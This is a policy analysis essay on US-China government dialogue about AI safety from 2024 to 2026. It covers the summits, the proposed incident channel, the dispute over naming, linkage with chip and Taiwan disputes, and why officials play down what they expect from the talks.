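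An exchange on testing would be a modest step, since neither government would have to require any tests. Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be more ambitious, because each government would have to consider imposing obligations on its own companies, which Trump has been reluctant to do.

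### Did the November round take place?

No public evidence confirms that the dialogue has met, though there were plans for it. The White House had said the dialogue would meet by November, and Bessent was due to see He in Shenzhen to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing models and a line for AI emergencies, according to Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push* also cites three people briefed on the preparations who spoke of AI discussions around the summit.

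On his return, Bessent told CNBC what the two presidents had agreed about military AI. Mint's report of the interview mentions in passing that Bessent had his own conversation with the Chinese, so he may well have discussed AI with He. But nobody seems to have published an account of such a session, and nobody has called it a round of the dialogue. Five days after the presidents met, Caixin still described the next round as set for November, which suggests its editors did not think it had taken place in Shenzhen.

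That leaves 27 November, the date UDN gave in advance. The two sides may have met quietly that day, held a video call, or postponed the round. If they met, their silence would be odd, since both governments had readily announced the dialogue in September.

The delay matters because practical work was on hold until the round. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, several people familiar with the discussions said the incident channel was not yet operating and the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. They did not explain what was holding up the channel.

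### What unofficial dialogues contribute

Scholars and former officials continued to meet during the long gap between the Geneva and New York talks, because unofficial dialogue does not need a mandate. It is also a good way to test ideas. If a Chinese professor suggests a ban on AI in nuclear command, US officials can learn how Chinese experts react to it without having to respond themselves.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of meetings among leading scientists. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist, helped convene the first in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, a system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. At a third meeting, in Venice that September,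 participants urged governments to prepare together for AI emergencies.

Two years later, the official agenda resembles some of this. Bessent's concern about uncontrollable agents and the spread of biological weapons capabilities is close to the Beijing red lines, and the incident channel is a small version of what the scientists wanted in Venice. This doesn't prove that the scientists influenced the agenda, because by September 2026 Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face had made these dangers obvious to any official who followed the news.

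Similar wording can wrongly suggest that one speaker influenced another. Roytburg points out that when Xi said in Washington that AI should always be under human control, he repeated almost word for word what speakers, including Bengio, had told the UN Security Council a day earlier. But Xi did not need to borrow the phrase from them, because the Chinese government had already used almost the same one in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

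A second group has focused on military AI. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing began bringing American and Chinese experts together in 2019. John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, wrote about the discussions the following year. The experts had considered which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how people should supervise those weapons.

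By the time Biden and Xi made their promise about nuclear weapons in Lima, the group had spent five years working on human control of military AI. People like Fu know how to reach senior officials, so the group may have helped Beijing become comfortable with the idea. But the promise also has an official origin, because the United States had already committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping humans involved in nuclear decisions, and had then urged China to do the same. Better evidence of the group's influence would be an official crediting it, or an unusual definition from its papers appearing in a government text.

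Unofficial participants can also help prepare official talks. Before setting out its agenda for November, Yuyuan Tantian spoke to a central participant in the unofficial US-China meetings, a former OpenAI engineer, and Jerry McNerney, a California state senator. McNerney suggested that federal cooperation might be slow and that California could start alone, building trust and writing rules that others could copy later. California's rules could matter a great deal because many of the leading American laboratories are there, but a state senator cannot make commitments to Beijing on behalf of the federal government.

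### When another dispute interrupts the talks

China has cancelled talks with the United States before because of disputes over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. In August 2022, three days after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, arrived in Taiwan, China cancelled talks between senior military commanders, annual talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation against drugs, which were even less related to Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military contacts only in November 2023, and senior commanders did not speak until September 2024.

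In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks with Washington on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. The two countries had held only one round, in November 2023.

These are clear examples of linkage, and Beijing chose its targets sensibly. Washington wanted the military and nuclear talks more than Beijing did, partly because China has the smaller nuclear arsenal and has been reluctant to reveal much about it. China could therefore stop the talks to show its anger without losing much. But talks meant to prevent accidents are most useful when relations are bad, which is when this sort of linkage stops them.

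Beijing does not always link talks to other disputes. Its delegation took part in the Geneva talks even though Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors that day. When Beijing suspended the nuclear talks two months later, it did not suspend the AI talks.

The American chip rule of 16 November 2026 tested this again. Data centres outside the United States that serve customers in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users before they can access the chips. The rule also requires additional licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that someone will divert the chips. Bessent had pushed for action for months, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a softer approach. The administration published the rule hours before Trump left for Asia.

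The rule could hurt China badly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. Almost 40% of the total would come from sources now under scrutiny, although the effect depends on how strictly Washington enforces the rule. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the rule as the administration's calibrated attempt to tighten weak controls without antagonising Beijing too much.

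On the day Trump and Xi met, Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong said China "firmly opposes" the latest American restrictions, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*. In the same remarks, he announced that a new trade council had held its first meeting and that its agriculture group would meet soon. The ministry also said the chip rule violated understandings between the two presidents, and it warned of countermeasures.

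On 24 November, Beijing then extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension, in place since a trade truce in late 2025, was due to end on 27 November, so Beijing could have retaliated by letting it lapse. The extension brought it in line with other parts of the truce that last until 10 January. In The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was trying to keep the AI dispute from spreading to the truce, while remaining free to escalate if Washington tightened its controls further.

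Xi had reasons for patience that did not exist in 2022. He faces a major Communist Party congress in 2027 and wants stable relations with the United States until then. He also seems to trust his personal relationship with Trump. Beijing is more sensitive about Taiwan than about chips, so we cannot infer from this restraint how China would react to, say, a large American arms sale to the island.

The AI dialogue could also stop even if the trade truce holds. If the 27 November round did not take place, the chip rule is an obvious possible cause, since the same two officials deal with both subjects, but there is no direct evidence for this. Congress is expected to consider more export controls in its annual defence bill in December, which may test the dialogue again.

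### Whether to talk at all

Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that dialogue is how Washington finds out where China is going with AI and what its successes and failures are. In her view, if the United States stays away, it loses a chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, and even to exploit them.

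Chinese officials can read this too, and may say less as a result. But even a guarded delegation reveals something by the questions it asks and the subjects it avoids. In Geneva, for example, the Americans could at least see how much the chip restrictions bothered Beijing.

Talks may also keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, worries about this danger. Officials who already know how the other side investigates such incidents would be more likely to give it a convincing explanation.

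The most common objection to the talks is that Beijing will use them to get chips. Daniel Remler, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, expects Chinese officials to bring up export controls even though the administration says these are not negotiable. He calls the controls the main obstacle to China's progress in AI. Chinese officials might argue, as a China Daily editorial did on 12 November, that Washington contradicts itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting exports of high technology to China. An American negotiator who badly wanted an agreement on safety might be tempted to loosen the controls to get one.

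So far, that has not happened. The November rule tightened the controls, and the two presidents still discussed AI. Remler reads the rule as a signal from Bessent that cooperation on AI risks will not come at the expense of national security. The danger would grow if Washington came to value the talks more, because Beijing could then gain more by threatening to leave.

Another objection to the talks is that they could leak sensitive information. Trump does not want to share the American lead in technology with China, and delegates discussing safety can reveal more than they intend. If American experts explain how they test whether a model can break into a power grid, they may also teach the other side how to build a model that can. Triolo thinks the incident channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information. But much of what delegations need to discuss is less sensitive.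 They can define an incident, or explain which ministry would investigate it, without describing how a model works. The objection is much stronger when they discuss test methods.

Dialogue could also create false comfort. The National Institute for Public Policy complains that Washington overlooks arms control violations to protect the negotiations, and the same could happen with AI talks. An administration that has praised its talks with China may not want to admit that they achieve nothing, or that Chinese hackers are still at work. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology policy at Harvard, doubts that China will want any discussion that draws attention to its spying. If she is right, the two governments could hold friendly meetings for years without addressing some of the most dangerous things they do to each other.

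Melanie Sisson of Brookings does not expect major breakthroughs either, but she thinks even a modest agreement could become a foundation for later ones. That is a reasonable reply if it is possible to tell whether the agreement works. An incident channel would meet this standard because officials could test it, but a series of exchanges of views would not. After Geneva, there is good reason to judge the dialogue by what its delegations finish between meetings.

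American support for the talks also depends on the belief that the United States is ahead in AI, and that belief could change. Bessent said in May that he would not expect talks if China were ahead, and Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve them. If Chinese models caught up, Washington would have more to learn from Beijing about the risks of advanced AI but might be less willing to hold talks.

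## What leaders' summits add

Every agreement on AI that the United States and China announced in 2026 came out of a meeting between Trump and Xi. But officials had prepared at least some of these agreements beforehand, and people other than the presidents will have to carry them out.

### What presidents can do that officials can't

A summit gives officials a deadline. After Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold AI talks, more than four months went by without any. On 3 September, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) still gave May 2024 as the date of the last official round. The delegations met on 20 September, three days before Xi's visit to Washington began. Officials can move an ordinary date, but if they miss a summit, their president has nothing to announce. With such a deadline, though, they tend to agree on whatever they can finish in time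 and leave the hard parts for later.

Presidents can also overrule their own agencies. An intelligence service may object to telling a rival about AI accidents, and a delegation of diplomats cannot overrule it. Trump has used his authority both to close off options and to open them. Just before the September talks, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). That ruled out negotiating limits before he and Xi had met. Two months later he promised joint guardrails, a change in American policy too large for Bessent to have made on his own.

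Leaders can also trade across issues, because they are responsible for all of them. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, the United States agreed to lower its tariffs on Chinese goods from 57% to 47% and China promised more help against fentanyl, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025). A customs official and a drugs official could not have made that deal. There is no public sign that either president has made such a trade to get a promise on AI. Doing so might help secure something difficult, such as access to test results. But if China accepted an AI rule in return for lower tariffs, a later dispute over tariffs could end the AI rule too.

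Finally, a president who announces an agreement will be embarrassed if it fails, so he has a reason to make his officials keep it. That reason is stronger if others could tell that he had broken his word. If Xi promised to report every serious AI incident within 24 hours, a single late report would break the promise, whereas almost any meeting would fulfill a promise to exchange views.

### Beijing and Washington

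Xi had already suggested in Busan that the two countries cooperate on AI, though The Diplomat noted that it was unclear how the White House responded. In Beijing the following May, the two presidents agreed that their governments would discuss it. Bessent first made the agreement public, and the Chinese foreign ministry then confirmed it, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. The ministry's announcement, as Xinhua reported it, included no date or agenda. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found that the Beijing summit produced few major new deals of any kind.

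The Washington summit produced more, but officials had already discussed the incident channel in New York before Xi arrived, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). China's commerce ministry later described the agreement on AI as one result of the trade teams' talks of 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Trump and Xi did not hold their main talks until 24 September.

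Xi used the talks to argue for cooperation. He said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and "not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Trump said little about AI in public that day. On the Saturday, he told reporters that the United States was ahead by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News.

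The two governments published separate documents instead of a joint statement. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces most of its wording. The next day, China's State Council, its cabinet, published a list of eight outcomes, also available as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh item on the Chinese list, between the items on drug enforcement and pandas. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' passages on AI one after the other.

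| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders "agreed to use the term 'super intelligence'" | Nothing |
| The dialogue | The countries "established" the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" the China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
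| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Who runs the channel | Nothing | Nothing |
| What counts as an incident | Nothing | Nothing |

The passages are so alike that the two sides almost certainly worked from a common draft. The difference between "by" and "in" probably matters little, although only the American wording, read strictly, would allow a meeting in October. China's own commerce ministry used a third version, "before the end of November", and nobody seems to have argued about it.

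The White House described the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese list records only an agreement to establish it. Yet both governments referred to the "next" exchange, and China's commerce ministry, which did the negotiating, said outright that a first session had taken place. The Chinese list may simply be worded more cautiously than the ministry's statement.

The shared omissions are more serious. The commerce ministry named He Lifeng and Bessent as the officials who would set up the dialogue, but neither government named anyone to run the channel. A vice premier and a Treasury secretary will not staff a hotline around the clock. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times before the summit that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it. Neither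 published text identifies the staff, and how much each government cares is hard to judge from any text.

### The dispute over the name

On the Monday before the summit, Bessent told reporters that the new mechanism would be called the U.S.-China AI Dialogue. By Friday night the White House was calling it the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because, he told reporters, it "means it's fake, and it's not fake".

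Trump also claimed Xi's support for the new name, writing in a post quoted by Mint that Xi "seemed to like" it. In the fact sheet, this became an agreement between the two leaders. The Chinese foreign ministry replied politely without confirming or denying the agreement, and the Chinese government kept writing "AI". Xi may well have said something polite about the name that Trump took for agreement.

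The dispute has done no visible harm, because both governments know they mean the same technology, but it could cause trouble if they ever write detailed rules. In ordinary English, a superintelligence is a system far more capable than people, so the term "SI incident" could be read to exclude a hospital shutdown caused by a crude program. A definition would solve this, and the two sides need one anyway.

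The name is also an example of how a White House account can go further than the Chinese one, and the September texts contain others. The White House wrote that the leaders agreed Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon", while in the Chinese version Iran should honour its own commitment not to develop one. The fact sheet mentions that Trump argued for arms control talks among the United States, Russia and China, but the Chinese list does not include this.

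### Three accounts of Shenzhen

The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November differ even more. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two sides had agreed to the military pledge. Rediff (2026) presented his words alongside Xinhua's report, which described a proposal by Xi about AI in general. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control.

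Trump gave a different account again, also on 20 November. KJZZ reported that he said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super," before announcing that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". He was describing something they would do in future, and he did not say whether it involved the military.

The accounts do not contradict each other. The presidents talked for some time and then had an unplanned lunch, so each side may have reported the part it cared about. The Chinese readout also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, which Beijing could take to include guardrails. But the White House had not published a readout when that article appeared. Bessent's account and Xinhua's share only the point that people should stay in control, and Centrum.cz was right to ask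 whether the presidents had agreed on rules or merely expressed a common attitude.

In a speech in New York nine days earlier, Bessent said that, besides testing, he expected the two sides to exchange practices for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American officials therefore had human control on their agenda before the presidents met, which may be where the military promise came from. Neither government has announced any result on testing.

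### Why summit promises fade

Presidents have little time for detail. The formal meeting in Shenzhen lasted about an hour, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, and AI was only one of its subjects. Vague wording lets them finish on time and describe the agreement in terms their own publics prefer. Trump can tell Americans that he has not slowed the country down, while Xi can present the same agreement as cooperation between equals. But the disagreement they avoided returns when officials try to apply the text. According to The Diplomat, several informal US-China deals in 2025 failed because the two sides disagreed about what they had agreed to.

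Even the most general phrases can hide a disagreement. In May the two presidents called for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). In September, over tea with their wives, they agreed to add "respect", according to People's Daily's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi then said that this includes respecting the other side's "core interests", a term Beijing uses for Taiwan, among other things. Trump may not have thought he was accepting anything about Taiwan.

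Personal rapport is another weak foundation, though it has been useful. The November chip restrictions could easily have spoiled the Shenzhen summit, but Xi went to the airport to meet Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and told him that diplomacy between heads of state was "irreplaceable". Trump replied that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office. His successor will inherit the September texts without the friendship, and may see the whole arrangement as Trump's personal project.

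The Geneva talks of 2024 ended in much the same way. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post that helped lead it survived the change of president. A dialogue run by permanent staff with a budget is more likely to last than one run by a few political appointees.

Poor follow-up is probably the weakness that matters most for AI, and the same summits show that it can be avoided. Trump and Xi chartered a Board of Trade in Beijing in May. By September it had recommendations for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and a working group on agriculture. It held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to China's commerce ministry. Over the same period, the AI talks have had only one confirmed session. Their channel does not yet seem to work, and their November round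 may not have happened.

The trade board had the advantage of a numerical target, which exporters in both countries wanted its officials to reach. In the Chinese list, the presidents also instruct their teams to carry out the results of the trade talks. That instruction may cover the AI item, which has none of its own, because the commerce ministry counts AI among those results. Few people stand to earn anything from an AI incident channel, so if the presidents do not ask about it, perhaps nobody with power will.

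### Geneva and Reykjavik

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985, more than six years after the previous American-Soviet summit. They settled none of their main disputes about weapons, and the meeting is now best known for the statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

The rest of their joint statement was more practical. Reagan and Gorbachev called for faster progress in the arms talks already under way in Geneva, and said they saw common ground on deep cuts in nuclear arms and an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles. They agreed that their foreign ministers would meet regularly. They also asked experts to study centres for reducing nuclear risk, and less than two years later the two governments signed an agreement to set them up. After Geneva, negotiators had a single text in which both leaders told them what to do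 next. Neither the Washington nor the Shenzhen summit gave the AI delegations such definite instructions.

Even so, the arms talks stalled. In September 1986 Gorbachev proposed a quick meeting to get them moving, and the two leaders met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October. They went much further than their officials would have dared. Experts from both sides worked through the night on limits for long-range weapons. The leaders agreed in outline to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe and to limit each side to 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere. They even discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons.

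The meeting then collapsed over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned shield against missiles. Gorbachev would accept the cuts only as a package that also required the United States to confine work on the shield to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused. They went home without an agreement or even a joint statement, and many people regarded Reykjavik as a failure.

In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate intermediate-range missiles separately from other arms issues. That December in Washington, he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all of the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty was stricter than the Reykjavik outline, which would have let each side keep 100 warheads.

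The Reykjavik summit was only one cause of the treaty. Reagan had proposed abolishing these missiles in 1981, and negotiators had argued about them for years. The treaty became possible only when Gorbachev dropped a linkage he had insisted on at the summit. But at Reykjavik, Soviet officials learned that Reagan would not trade away his missile shield, and American officials learned that Gorbachev would accept very deep cuts. Without the summit, they might have taken much longer to find this out.

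Reykjavik also shows the danger of letting leaders improvise. Reagan offered to abolish all ballistic missiles without first consulting his military chiefs. The offer alarmed them, as well as the allies who relied on American nuclear weapons for their defence. If Gorbachev had dropped his condition that evening, the United States would have had to carry out a promise that nobody had examined. A president who promised a specific form of "joint guardrails" on AI after an hour's conversation could create a similar problem.

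Reagan and Gorbachev were bargaining over missiles that their experts could count and had studied for years. Trump and Xi have no such shared list of AI systems or incidents, and a summit cannot create one. Unless officials do some of this counting and study first, a summit on AI like the one at Reykjavik would probably fail as Reykjavik did, but teach the two sides less.

### What the summits of 2026 caused

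The Beijing summit gave officials permission to talk about AI, which they had not previously had under Trump. The presidents could have given that permission by telephone, and Wang Yi counted five calls between them since Trump's return to office (Los Angeles Times, *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*). But Xi had been suggesting cooperation on AI since Busan, and he seems to have got an answer because both men wanted something to announce during the visit.

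The Washington summit affected the timing of the incident channel more than its content. The trade teams had already agreed on the channel before the presidents held their talks. Lawmakers and people in the AI industry were pressing Trump for a safety agreement, so something like it might have come eventually. But the two teams probably would not have met that week if Xi had not been coming. The new name is the only part of the September results that clearly came from a president.

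It is harder to explain why Trump held a different position after Shenzhen than before. KJZZ noted that he announced the guardrails while facing growing technical outages at home, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director. Those outages may have influenced him more than anything Xi said. But the summit gave him a way to change his mind. Guardrails that apply to both countries avoid his earlier objection that rules would help China win, and he could announce them only after meeting Xi.

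The next test is the G20 summit in Miami. Trump has told Fox News that Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). If summit deadlines prompt progress, as they seemed to in September, the AI delegations should meet, or at least finish something, in the days before 14 December. If they do neither, AI has probably become a lower priority among the things the two presidents want to announce.

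## Why officials promise little before the talks

Before a meeting on AI, American and Chinese officials rarely say what they hope to get from it, and when they do, they usually say they expect little.

At a briefing before the Geneva talks in May 2024, an American official told reporters not to expect "any particular deliverables" and added, "We're not looking to develop a joint statement." Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024) said the officials at the briefing "seemed at pains to lower expectations".

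Three days before Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, a reporter asked what Biden most wanted to get from the meeting. An official replied that there was "not a long list of outcomes or deliverables" (White House, *Background Press Call on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). The officials on the call mentioned AI only when describing earlier work, and they did not hint at the statement on nuclear weapons that the presidents were about to make.

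Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, American officials wanted to "open up a conversation" about a communication channel on AI. One of them said its form was "yet to be determined" (Hunnicutt and Bose, *Trump and China's Xi set for talks spanning Iran, nuclear, trade*, 2026). The Chinese embassy declined to comment. Chinese scholars often make the forecasts that Chinese officials avoid, and Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said not to expect "particularly substantial, major breakthroughs" (Khaleej Times, *World's 2 most powerful leaders to meet during Trump's China visit*, 2026).

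In September, American officials confirmed that AI was on the agenda in Washington but declined to predict the outcome, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi talks to focus on AI, trade, rare earths*. The Chinese foreign ministry, responding to an American debate about AI safety, accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The Business Times' *Trump pageantry for Xi will mask feud over US-China AI race* reported that both governments had played down the chances of either a breakthrough or a quarrel. Edgard Kagan, a former American diplomat, told the newspaper there had been "a surprising lack of signalling" about major goals.

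Officials were less cautious before Shenzhen. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent mentioned a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, as well as exchanges on testing and human control, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning hoped that leaders at the wider Asia-Pacific meeting would reach practical agreements on AI, Daily Sabah reported. But Bessent mainly promised to "exchange best practices", a commitment that is easy to meet.

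### Bargaining at home and abroad

An agreement has to satisfy people at home as well as the other government. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam compared diplomacy to playing at two tables. A negotiator bargains with a foreign government at one table and, at the other, with legislators, ministries, companies and anyone else at home who can block a deal. Putnam called the range of agreements that these people would accept a "win-set". Two governments can make a deal only where their win-sets overlap. People at home can also block a deal without a formal vote. For example, a security service could ruin an incident channel by quietly withholding information.

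Suppose the two governments are negotiating how much each must tell the other about a serious AI incident, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 10 (everything). Congress would accept anything from 3 to 6, because less would look useless and more would expose American secrets. The Chinese security services would accept anything from 1 to 4, so a deal is possible between 3 and 4. If Bessent promised on television to get at least a 5, he would narrow the American range to 5 to 6, and the two ranges would no longer overlap unless he backed down.

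In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon argued that a leader who makes a public threat in a military crisis and then backs down loses standing at home. He called this loss an audience cost. It makes threats more believable, because a leader who would lose a lot of standing by backing down is less likely to do it. The argument applies more loosely to a president who promises an agreement and comes home without one.

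Such a president is often safer promising nothing, because nobody can blame him for missing a target he never set. To use invented numbers, suppose an agreement would earn him 6 points of credit at home, while failing to deliver a promised one would lose him 10. If he promises nothing and has a 30% chance of success, he can expect to gain 1.8 points on average. A promise would leave him better off only if it raised the chance of success to about 74%, and few promises would raise it that much. The Geneva meeting produced no decisions, as expected, and both governments still expressed satisfaction, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

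Officials sometimes have to lower hopes that other people have raised. Before the Beijing summit, one official denied press reports of a massive Chinese investment plan. The official suspected that people in the private sector who wanted such a plan "were projecting" (Talcott, 2026, *Trump trip to China to focus on Iran, AI, and trade*).

Trump may have less to fear from audience costs than Fearon's theory suggests. He rejected guardrails in September and announced them in November, with little sign that the reversal hurt him politically. But that reversal was towards an agreement, and promising one and failing to get it might embarrass him more.

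### Other reasons for caution

A government that seems desperate for an agreement encourages the other side to ask for more in return. Both governments have been keener in private than in public. Before the Beijing summit, China proposed a formal AI dialogue led by Bessent and a Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min, according to a source quoted in Deccan Herald's *Tech rivalry, distrust sap summit hopes for Trump-Xi AI push*. ANI's *Super Intelligence will be a big topic* reported that American officials declined to give a firm negotiating position in September. Two days after one of their briefings, their colleagues in New York proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents. At least a draft of that proposal probably existed by the time of the briefing. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua then reported only that the two sides had discussed issues "relating to AI",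 according to Rediff's *Days after signing sanctions bill, Trump may receive Xi at airport* (2026).

Critics at home can make even a friendly meeting politically risky. The day before Xi arrived in Washington, Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he would have advised Trump not to invite Xi for "such a lavish welcome". If a senior member of the president's own party objects to the welcome, American officials will be slow to publicize concessions. Xi's critics are much harder to see from outside China, so it is difficult to say how much they influence Chinese officials.

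Disagreements within a government also give officials reason to promise little, since colleagues may contradict them the next day. In September, Trump's team was still divided over whether to negotiate with China at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). In November, Trump said of Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that one "wants to be friendly with China" and the other "wants to have a blowup", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China*. Such divisions explain officials' caution in September better than their behavior in November, when Bessent gave the most detailed preview of any of these meetings despite his quarrel with Lutnick. They were arguing about chips, which may have left him freer to talk about safety.

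The best evidence that allies influence what officials promise comes from the Geneva talks. An American official said Washington had consulted its allies "quite extensively" and that they understood the "limited nature" of the talks. The official also contrasted the talks with the "more comprehensive and intensive" work the United States did with like-minded partners. Modest aims make it easier to reassure allies in this way. In 2026 Trump discussed Xi's visit with the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, but there is no sign that her views affected what officials said about AI.

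Officials may also predict little because they expect the talks to achieve little. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Deccan Herald that one side sees AI as a danger to contain, while the other sees containment as an attack on a technology with many uses. The dispute over chips is an example. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told reporters in November that a recent forensic study had found that every advanced Chinese model relied on the most advanced American chips. If that is right, Beijing most wants access to those chips, which is the concession Washington is least willing to make.

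Senior American officials also doubted that they could enforce or verify any agreement on AI. Wang Dong of Peking University thought major deals "politically out of reach for now" because both governments fear losing the AI race, according to AFP's *Trump To Host Xi Amid Pomp, Low Expectations* (2026). Biden also had only two months left in office when he met Xi in Lima. The Diplomat's *Biden, Xi Reflect on Evolutions in China-US Relations in Their Final Meeting* (2024) judged that new initiatives from a departing president were worth little.

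### Were the forecasts right?

| Meeting | Said beforehand | Result on AI | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No "deliverables" or joint statement | Neither | Accurate |
| Lima, November 2024 | "Not a long list of outcomes" | A statement that humans will decide on using nuclear weapons | Too low |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A chance to "open up a conversation" | Agreement to hold AI talks | Accurate |
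| Washington, September 2026 | No prediction from officials; Trump wanted AI left "exactly where it is" | Written agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel | Too low |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Exchanges on testing, human control and an incident channel | A spoken human-control pledge and talk of "joint guardrails"; no announced result on testing | Partly right |

These verdicts are based on what governments announced. None of the forecasts was too low if we count only arrangements that outsiders can see working, because the incident channel was still not operating in mid-November.

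Experts outside government had a mixed record too. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that an AI meeting before the Washington summit "now appears entirely unlikely". The delegations met three days after the newspaper published his remark. A week after the Geneva talks, RSIS (2024), a Singapore research school, warned that a new Trump administration might suspend the AI talks. They did lapse for more than a year after Trump returned to office.

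The caution before Geneva and Beijing seems to have been honest. In Washington it was at least partly a tactic, since the Americans were about to make a proposal they would not discuss. Lima is harder to judge. The nuclear statement needed Xi's consent, and American officials may not have been sure of it three days earlier. If they had announced it and he had then refused, they would have created an avoidable public failure.

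Five meetings are too few to show that officials habitually aim too low. If a missed forecast is equally likely to be too low or too high, two misses will both be too low a quarter of the time. The meetings are also not independent, because the same two presidents held three of them and Washington built on what they had agreed in Beijing. Nearly all the forecasts are American, and officials' private expectations may have been quite different. Most importantly, no meeting in the table followed an ambitious public promise, so the table offers no evidence of whether one would have helped or done harm.

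### Claiming more afterwards

Officials tend to make bigger claims after a meeting than before it. After Shenzhen, Bessent called the human-control pledge "very important" and presented it as one of the major achievements of Trump's Asia trip, according to The Straits Times, though no published text records the pledge.

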